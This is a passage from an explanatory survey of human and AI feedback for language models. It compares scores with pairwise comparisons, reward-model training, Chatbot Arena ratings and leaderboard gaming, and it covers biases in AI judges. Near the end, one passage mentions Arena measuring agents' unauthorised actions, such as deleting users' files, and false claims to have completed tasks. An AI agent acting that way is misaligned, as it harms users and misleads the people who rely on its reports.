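| 3 | 86% | 98% |
| 6 | 98% | Over 99% |

Comparing has the largest advantage over scoring when two items differ moderately in quality. When they are nearly equal, both formats are only slightly better than chance, and when one is far better, both are nearly always right. This applies to a single judgement, and if many people judge the same close pair, a small advantage per answer adds up.

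Ratings and comparisons can also be used in turn. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. Goldberger and Rudi note that a thumbs up or down can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, though it may mean different things to different raters. Early comparisons are often wasted, because learning which of the two worst candidates is worse doesn't help to find the best. Their method can therefore start with ratings to find the promising candidates and then use comparisons to choose among them. They tested it in simulations, not with human raters.

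How much comparing helps also depends on the criterion. In Zhao's study, it improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. Having a second painting to compare against helps people more when the written standard is vague.

Comparing can also fail when both answers are bad. Arabzadeh and Clarke warn that it may then create "nothing but noise".

Long or specialised answers probably reduce the advantage of comparing too, though this is an inference from the results for text. Someone comparing two legal memos has to remember the first while reading the second. If the rater doesn't know enough to tell whether either memo is right, comparing them doesn't supply that knowledge. Raters may then rely on the same shortcut, as Ziegler's seem to have done with copied text, and agree closely while choosing the worse answer.

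## Which kind of feedback trains the better model?

People are somewhat more consistent when they compare outputs than when they score them, but this doesn't settle which kind of feedback trains the better model. A reward model learns from thousands of judgements, so it can average out some inconsistency, and it may learn more from a noisier label if that label holds more information. The direct test is to collect both kinds of feedback on the same outputs, train a model on each, and compare the models. Christiano's team ran a version of this test in 2017, but a program supplied the scores. Three later studies collected both scores and comparisons of text from people. The results favour scores in one study and lean towards comparisons in another, while in the third the two did about equally well.

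### Translations of TED talks

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) wanted to adapt a German-to-English translation program to TED talks using only people's judgements of its output. They took 400 pairs of machine translations, with the two in each pair similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 students picked the better translation in each pair or "no preference". The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to measure how consistently each student judged them.

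Agreement in the table is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. The program scored 27.0 before this training.

| | Raw scores | Standardised scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
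| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with quality | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training | – | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students agreed with each other about equally whether they compared pairs or gave scores. They were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Standardising each rater's scores improved agreement between scorers, and comparisons have no equivalent correction. The students found comparing slightly easier, with an average rating of 5.7 against 4.8 for scoring, where 10 meant very easy.

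Two of the researchers later reported a much larger gap in favour of scores. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) give the agreement between raters as 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for pairs, and conclude that comparisons are not easier to judge in translation. Those figures cover only 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 comparers, because they exclude the students who contradicted themselves most, with a different cut-off for each group. When the researchers removed the most disputed translations instead, pairs came out slightly ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32, so the study is best read as showing no clear difference in reliability.

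For the scores, the researchers averaged each translation's standardised scores and fitted a regression to the averages. For the pairs, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the share of students who chose each translation. Because 800 translations are far too few to train a neural network, they drew about 80% of the training batches from 90,000 other translations that a program had scored.

The researchers tested both reward models on 1,314 new translations, measuring quality by the number of edits each translation needed to match a human one. Both models' predictions correlated weakly with this measure, but the correlation was clearly higher for the model trained on scores. Training the translation program against that model also gave better results, by 0.3 BLEU. The total gain was modest compared with the up to 7 points that training on real translations of TED talks would have added.

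Human reliability probably doesn't explain the advantage of scores, because the same gap appeared when a program supplied both kinds of feedback. The correlations were 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8. Part of the explanation may be that comparisons can't determine the offset between prompts, which here are sentences. The correlation test seems to rank translations of different sentences together. If so, a model that ordered the translations of every sentence perfectly could still do badly on it. This would also fit the narrower gap in BLEU, because the missing offset is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning.

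### When scores and choices disagree

A different question is whether people who score two answers and people who compare them favour the same one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them. They then turned the scores into choices and set them beside the direct comparisons:

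| | Comparers chose A | Comparers chose B | Comparers said "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scored higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| B scored higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Equal scores | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on 59.4%. (The figure of 58% in the paper's introduction belongs to the AI annotator, GPT-3.5, and the researchers seem to have swapped the two.)

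Most of this disagreement comes from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Scores often tied because about 80% of answers got more than 4 out of 7, which left little room to separate them.

Ties don't explain all of the disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The two formats matched on 40.6% of all pairs, not much more than the roughly 33% expected by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win.

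It is harder to say whether the format caused the disagreement. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, and people disagree about chatbot answers anyway. One comparer agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point where only one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also showed people two answers side by side and asked for a score for each. When turned into choices, these scores disagreed with the separately collected scores on 58% of pairs, so two rounds of scoring differed as much as scoring and comparing did. The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they see answers together. Ordinary noise on answers of similar quality could produce the same figures, and only repeating each format under unchanged conditions would separate the two explanations.

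One of the researchers' examples supports their view. The instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". Neither answer followed it. The first was a short, plain question, and the second was a rambling story that gave away its own answer. Scorers checked each answer against the instruction and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, one of them because the plain question was "kind of boring in comparison".

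### Each format favoured its own model

Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements to train on, so they trained their reward models on labels from GPT-3.5. It gave 24,600 scores and 46,500 comparisons. About half of the comparisons were ties, which they dropped, so the two training sets were similar in size. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

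A randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time when people compared the answers directly. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a random answer:

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring each one | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each way of judging favoured the model trained on the same kind of feedback, by 5.9 points for comparisons and 0.7 points for scores. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be chance.

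The pattern was more even when GPT-3.5 did the judging and the researchers used a smaller reward model. The score-trained model did better when judged by scores, 47.7% to 42.0%, and the comparison-trained model did better when judged by comparison, 47.3% to 43.9%. The researchers also turned the scores into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that both reward models used the same loss. Each model still did better when judged in the format it was trained on, which suggests that the effect comes from the labels rather than the loss.

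These results can't show whether human scores or human comparisons train a better model, because the labels came from GPT-3.5. Those labels were also poorly suited to the test. GPT-3.5's scores and comparisons agreed on 42% of pairs, and unrelated labels with the same number of ties would have agreed on about 38%. But the experiment does reveal a weakness in the usual evidence for comparisons, because a team that trains on comparisons and measures success by win rate is using the test most likely to favor comparisons.

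### The same annotators, both formats

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, argue that earlier results couldn't show which kind of feedback trains the better model because each kind of reward model had learned from different data. They say a fair comparison needs the same prompts and answers for both formats, and human labels that were collected in the format used for training and are good enough to reveal a difference.

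They support the last requirement with results from RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. On its difficult chat questions, where guessing gets 50%, models trained on Anthropic's comparisons didn't exceed 60%. Neither did models trained on the scores in Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset. A similar model trained on the scores in HelpSteer2, a more carefully collected dataset, got over 80%. A 20-point gap between datasets would hide almost any effect of the format.

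The Nvidia team therefore used two kinds of labels from the same project. HelpSteer2 has two answers for each of about 10,000 prompts, and three to five annotators judged each pair. The annotators scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

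The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They removed pairs where even these three were far apart or where the average was close to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

The average preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is far better agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, as one would expect when the same people give both judgements in one sitting and the researchers average them. The comparisons still added detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores had a clear preference.

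To use the strength of each preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by a weight m of 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward gap is 1, a "slightly better" pair has a loss of 0.313 and a "much better" pair has a loss of 0.940, as though the strong preference appeared three times in the data. The comparison also included a margin loss from Meta's Llama 2 project, which subtracts m from the gap inside σ. With a gap of 1 and a "much better" label (m = 3), the margin loss is 2.127, so the model is penalised heavily even though it has the order right.

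All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta:

| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |

The standard method, which records only the winner, tied for last place. Preferences weighted by strength performed almost as well as scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. If they are right, the early developers who collected preference strengths and then ignored them lost some accuracy without any benefit.

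The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the differences are small. For each model, the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench result, so a gap of half a point means little. The amounts of data also differed slightly, because the researchers filtered the preferences more heavily. The annotators had also scored both answers carefully before comparing them, which may have made their preferences better than those of people who only compare.

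Wang and colleagues compared two sources of pairs for direct preference optimization, a training method that needs pairs. They didn't train a chatbot on each feedback format in its natural form. Pairs from the annotators' direct preferences gave better chatbots than pairs derived from helpfulness scores on two tests, AlpacaEval (40.4 to 32.6) and Arena Hard (52.8 to 47.7). The original Llama model scored 38.1 and 55.7, so training on the derived pairs made it worse on both tests. This suggests that developers whose method needs pairs should collect preferences directly rather than derive them from scores.

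### Why neither format wins every time

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) helps explain the mixed findings. Its theoretical analysis covers tasks in which the system makes a single choice in each situation, as a chatbot does when it gives one answer to a prompt. In this analysis, comparisons have no provable advantage over ratings if human bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both. When comparisons do better in practice, it is probably because people make milder errors when they compare. This matches the conclusion of Shah and colleagues about estimating quality, and it means that which kind of feedback works better can depend on the raters and the task.

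The number of raters may matter too, though this is an inference from the studies' designs. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 16 students per translation, Wang and colleagues averaged three annotators per answer, and in both studies scores did at least as well as comparisons. Averaging removes much of the noise that makes single scores unreliable, and it keeps information that a choice leaves out, namely how good each output is and how much better one is than the other. Bansal and colleagues trained on single labels, and there comparisons had the larger advantage. Many preference datasets have only one human judgement per pair, and the two studies that averaged labels don't show that one quick score would be as useful as one quick comparison.

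How a reward model uses the scores could also affect the result. Regression treats all steps on the scale as equal. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the ratings as classes to predict, and tests this approach with both human and simulated ratings.

Even when a simulation removes human error, no format always works best. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) had a program produce six kinds of feedback for ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" that gave the average reward for a group of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Agents trained on either of the last two kinds usually did best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Descriptions may still not be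 the best thing to ask people for, because the program could state the average reward exactly and a person could not.

The care taken over the labels has had larger effects than their format. Before the TED study, Kreutzer worked on a project that tried and failed to improve translations of product titles with 148,000 star ratings from an online shop's users. The researchers blamed unreliable ratings. The TED study then succeeded with scores for 800 translations. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, leaving out two of the steps for cleaning the preferences lowered the best model's RewardBench result by 1.4 points, nearly as much as the gap between training on helpfulness scores and training on plain binary preferences.

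The experiments give no good reason to think that comparisons generally train better models than scores, and they don't show that scores are better. Kreutzer's reward models learned mostly from automatic scores, Bansal's learned from an AI's labels, and Wang's most important comparison has results only for the reward model. A decisive experiment would have one group of people score answers and another compare the same answers at equal cost, train a large chatbot on each set of labels, and judge the resulting chatbots using both scores and comparisons. None of these studies did all of that.

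### Training on both

Scores and comparisons contain partly different information, so a developer can use both. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness scores and then on the strength-weighted preferences. The second stage raised its RewardBench result from 93.0 to 93.7, and moving the weights further in the direction of that stage's changes raised it to 94.1. The resulting model was the best of more than 140 on the public leaderboard at the time.

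Two checks suggest that the preferences added something new. Reusing the helpfulness scores in the second stage, converted into pairs, gave 92.9, no better than before. Using only the winner of each preference gave 92.7. The order of the stages also mattered. Training on preferences first and scores second gave only 92.2, perhaps because the preference model's rewards ranged from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness scores it then had to predict ranged from 0 to 4.

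Zhao and colleagues turned comparisons into scores before training. In this part of their work on Chinese paintings, Qwen3-VL-8B, an AI model that can read images, judged unlabelled paintings from one of the three categories. It was then trained on its own judgements, without human labels. The model first compared 50 paintings in all 1,225 possible pairs, which gave each an Elo rating. It then compared every other painting with 10 of those 50, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 1 to 5.

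The researchers measured how closely the model's ranking of other paintings matched the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. The untrained model reached 0.504. Training on its own direct scores raised this to 0.557, training on its majority preferences to 0.628, and training on the converted scores to 0.709. The model trained on majority preferences also gave scores in a narrow band near the top of the scale. The test somewhat favours the converted scores, because the researchers had built the expert ranking in much the same way, using comparisons to set the order and ratings to set the scale.

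Scores and comparisons can also go into a single statistical model. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, t. In the simplest case, comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and, with a suitable choice of scale,

P(thumbs up for A) = σ(r(A) − t)

The model learns the neutral point t along with the rewards. Suppose comparisons put A one point above B, and half of the raters give A a thumbs up. Then r(A) equals t, and B should get a thumbs up from σ(−1), or about 27%, of raters. The ratings are needed to determine t because comparisons only measure the distance between the two items.

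Fageot and colleagues simulated a fixed budget for judgements and found a case where mixing ratings and comparisons beat using either alone. This happened when the order of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those items. Ratings are cheap and cover every item, but many of the best items get the same top score. Comparisons can separate those items, at a higher cost per judgement. How much a real project would gain depends on that cost and on the kinds of errors people make, and the researchers had to assume both.

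## When are models evaluated by comparison, and when by score?

If people prefer one answer to another, a developer can train the model to make the better one more likely, even when both are poor. But evaluators often have to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and they can't determine that from a comparison.

Suppose a pharmacist compares two chatbots' answers to 100 questions about medicines and also marks each answer as acceptable or not. The figures are hypothetical:

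| Questions | Chatbot X's answer | Chatbot Y's answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | X |
| 20 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Y |
| 15 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | X |
| 10 | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Y |

X wins 70% of the comparisons, but 85 of its 100 answers are unacceptable. Its win rate could be the same if all 200 answers from the two models were acceptable. A pass mark is less informative when both models pass nearly every question. If X passes on 98 questions and Y on 97, their pass rates barely differ, but the pharmacist may still prefer X's answers most of the time.

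The criteria people apply can also differ between training and evaluation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those mattered most to the researchers.

### Win rates and scores in the early papers

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the post's author had written. The smaller of their two models trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. The larger comparison-trained model won about 70% of the time, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

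Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For overall quality, a 4 meant an okay summary that "could be significantly improved", and a 7 meant an excellent one. The larger model got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

The scores show that the model was compared with weak human-written summaries, fewer than a quarter of which were excellent, and that more than half of its own summaries fell short of the top mark. The win rate alone suggests that the model summarises better than people do. The scores also show that the model had improved mostly in covering the important points.

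For news articles the researchers relied on scores, because the models trained on Reddit wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparison difficult. Copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23 on average, while the human-written summaries scored 5.54. The scores let the researchers find the 20 cases out of 143 in which the copied sentences led by at least three points, which a count of wins wouldn't have shown. In 13 of these cases the human summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

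Ouyang and colleagues reported mainly win rates, which varied with the model used for comparison. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred it to a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the labellers' answers 73% of the time.

Yes-or-no questions about each answer measured how often the models made up facts, which a win rate can't show. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Average scores on a scale from 1 to 7 largely agreed with the win rates. Although InstructGPT was trained on comparisons, the researchers used these absolute scores to choose the final models, picking them from the training runs that scored highest.

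Bansal and colleagues found that each way of judging tends to favour models trained on the same kind of feedback. Reporting both measures also guards against this bias.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known leaderboard built on human votes is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues write in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one grading standard.

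The site first used the Elo system from chess and then switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which gives better estimates. On the Elo scale, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The site doesn't show all pairs equally often, so it weights each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much.

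A rating describes a model's position among its competitors. A model rated 1200 should win 64% of votes against opponents rated 1100 but only 36% against opponents rated 1300, even if its answers are the same. Like a reward model's scores, the ratings have no natural zero, so someone has to fix one point on the scale, for example by setting one version of GPT-4 to 1000. Fixing that point doesn't show whether a model rated 1000 gives good answers.

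The gaps can also depend on which models are compared. Ouyang and colleagues trained another version of GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with their imitation-trained model, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, a lead of about 325 points. When labellers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78% of the time, a lead of about 220. A leaderboard without that direct comparison would have overstated the gap by roughly 100 points.

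This matters when a site retires models, because newer models are then never compared directly with the older ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. They argue that these removals make the ratings less reliable, especially for models with downloadable weights, which the site retired more often. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now promises a public list of all retired models.

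### Style and selective submission

Voters may reward an answer for its length and formatting as well as its content. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for four features: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The method adds the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + β · (s(A) − s(B)))

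Here s lists the style features of each answer, and β measures how much each feature sways voters. The remaining scores, r, estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

Arena reports that the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added a correction for emotional tone after newer models had become more expressive. These corrections can go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, so the corrected and uncorrected rankings are best read together.

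Developers can also raise a rating by choosing which model to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions anonymously and then publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Each rating depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of many ratings is likely to be too high.

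To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

How much a company gains this way is uncertain. The margins on the identical copies suggest a standard error of about 10 points. With errors of that size, the best of 10 identical models would on average score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. Larger gains require versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they had submitted some.

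LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is reasonable for the part of the gain that comes from luck, because the earlier choice doesn't affect new votes. It doesn't apply to the advantage developers get from trying many versions and releasing the one that voters like best. Arena still lets developers test several versions privately, but it now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. If a model joins the leaderboard before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

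Access to the site's prompts also gives developers an advantage. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A win rate measures what one group of people prefer on the prompts they happen to write, and developers can train a model to suit those preferences and prompts.

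### Changing standards

Arena's "both are bad" button collects an absolute judgement alongside the relative one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to check whether people's standards change. They studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout.

Their analysis assumes that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some threshold:

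"both are bad" if max(q(A), q(B)) < t

where q is the quality the voter perceives and t is the lowest quality they will accept. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose every time, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters did pick a winner, however, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024's data as at the start. The relative judgements were less steady in 2023, but there were few votes that year.

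The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and later newcomers were stricter from their first vote than earlier ones. The trend was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, which is evidence against harder prompts as the explanation. But the records contain no text, so the researchers could only control for labels such as language and difficulty. They also can't tell whether voters raised their threshold or got better at spotting flaws.

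Meanwhile, the average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. It takes both measures to see that the models had improved greatly and that users were still dissatisfied with about one pair in five.

Developers can correct an absolute measure for drift by continuing to test models that don't change. For each of 18 unchanged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from votes on the other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Stiennon's team took a similar precaution in 2020. In most batches of work, they had labellers compare summaries from the same imitation-trained model with the human summaries, and checked that preferences between the two stayed roughly constant.

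Sites like Arena now exist for coding, scientific questions and data analysis. *DSArena* (2026), which covers data analysis, combines votes with voters' reasons and objective measures of the reports and of how the code ran. Arena has also moved towards using measures other than votes for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in October 2026 it launched an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. An agent that deletes a user's files without permission has failed, regardless of how another agent performs.

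### Why machine translation went back to scores

Machine translation researchers have used both formats for longer than chatbot researchers have. At WMT, the field's main annual competition, judges at first scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept). Callison-Burch and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that judges agreed poorly on these scores, with a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When judges ranked translations instead, kappa was 0.37. Converting the fluency and adequacy scores into rankings gave kappas of only 0.28 and 0.31, respectively. The organisers then made ranking the main method, and in later years judges typically ranked five translations at a time.

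In 2016 the competition's organisers tried direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and rates on a slider from 0 to 100 how well it conveys the meaning of a human translation. They standardised each judge's scores and included deliberately damaged translations to identify careless judges. Direct assessment put the systems in a very similar order to ranking, and it became the official method in 2017. It also suits a large competition, because twenty systems form 190 pairs but need only 20 average scores. The winner's average also gives some idea of how good that system is.

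As translations improved, quick scores from crowdworkers became less useful. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in the output of leading WMT systems. Each major error usually lowered the score by 5 points and each minor error by 1. The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowdworkers', and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. For its main evaluation in 2024, WMT adopted a cheaper version in which judges mark major and minor errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

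The translation competition stopped using scores because judges disagreed, then returned to them with better quality control and a more precise task. Scoring this way is easier for translation than for chat, because a judge can check every phrase of a translation against the original text but has nothing comparable when marking errors in, for example, a birthday poem.

### Is win rate the only sound measure?

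Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, if preference data is the only evidence, every sound evaluation of a model is a form of win rate. This is a theoretical argument for judging models by comparison alone.

Their argument starts with one prompt, one answer from the model and one answer from an opponent, which they call the anchor. Here, the evaluation should rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Next, suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Its evaluation should then be the average of the evaluations for the two answers, weighted 60 to 40. The same rule should hold for a mixture of prompts or of opponents. Only one kind of formula meets all these conditions:

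evaluation = average of h(P(y over y₀))

The average covers the prompts, the model's answers y and the anchor's answers y₀, each weighted by how often it occurs. Here h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate.

This rules out some common measures. A developer might check how often a model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer in a fixed dataset than to the rejected one, but the model may rarely write either answer. For the same reason, the loss in direct preference optimization can improve while the win rate gets worse. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to measure win rates during training and use them to choose which version of the model to keep.

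The theorem leaves two choices open. One is the function h, which can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model beats the anchor 70% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. The first has the higher average win rate, 70% against 67%. If h is the logarithm of the odds, as in standard RLHF, the second model scores higher, 1.99 against 0.85.

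The other choice is the anchor, which leads to the main objection. The proof assumes that preferences are the only evidence, but preferences don't show whether an answer is adequate. In the pharmacist example, X's win rate against Y is 70% whether X's answers are mostly dangerous or all excellent. The theorem therefore gives developers who have only comparisons a good reason to use win rates, but it doesn't justify collecting only comparisons.

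A well-chosen anchor can make up for some of this. If the pharmacist wrote a barely acceptable answer to each question and compared X's answers with those, X would win about 15% of the time instead of 70%. That win rate would measure adequacy, but only because the pharmacist had already made an absolute judgement about what counts as acceptable.

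## Do comparisons work as well when an AI does the judging?

Language models now do much of the preference labeling and evaluation that people used to do. The case for comparisons, however, is based on human raters, who tire, drift in their standards, and use rating scales differently from one another. Comparing is supposed to reduce these problems. AI judges have different weaknesses, and their comparisons often depend on which answer they read first. In the most direct test so far, an irrelevant change of style reversed AI judges' comparisons about four times as often as it reversed their scores.

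### How an AI judge gives a verdict or a score

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains a question, one or two answers, and instructions for judging them. For a comparison, the instructions are to choose the better answer. The developer can read the verdict from the model's reply or look up the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict.

The order of the answers affects an AI judge's verdict, so developers usually ask it twice. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) swapped the answers for the second call and averaged the probabilities. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the reward model is trained on the average, 0.6, which carries more detail than a person's binary preference. Other developers record a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

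For a score, the judge sees one answer and rates it, for example from 1 to 10. The developer can then average the numbers, weighted by the probability of each:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the probabilities are 0.5 for a 7, 0.4 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 9, the score is 7.6. Another answer with probabilities of 0.5 for a 7, 0.4 for a 6 and 0.1 for an 8 scores 6.7. The most likely number is 7 in both cases, so the answers would tie without the averaging.

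### A more confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway each format. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that six chatbots had answered. Four open models, a small and a large version each of Llama and Qwen, first judged pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a different style, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes alone, and the judges tried again. The table shows how often the losing answer now won:

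| Change to the losing answer | By comparison | By score |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not reliably better. The large Llama model changed its comparisons more often than the small Llama model, but the large Qwen model changed them less often than the small Qwen model.

Some verdicts may have changed because the rewritten answers were better, so the researchers ran a second test with 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases when comparing the answers, but gave them equal scores in 84.6%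 to 93.2% of cases when scoring them.

### Are the scores only stable because they are coarse?

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass that test perfectly but be useless. Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting their scores by probability. Scores weighted this way would rarely tie exactly, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties, which could have hidden small preferences.

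Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. In each pair, one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Comparisons and scores both usually identified the better answer when the two had the same style. When the worse answer sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate. The scores therefore reflected real errors. But a missing paragraph is easy to spot in a single answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether scores can separate two correct explanations when one is slightly clearer.

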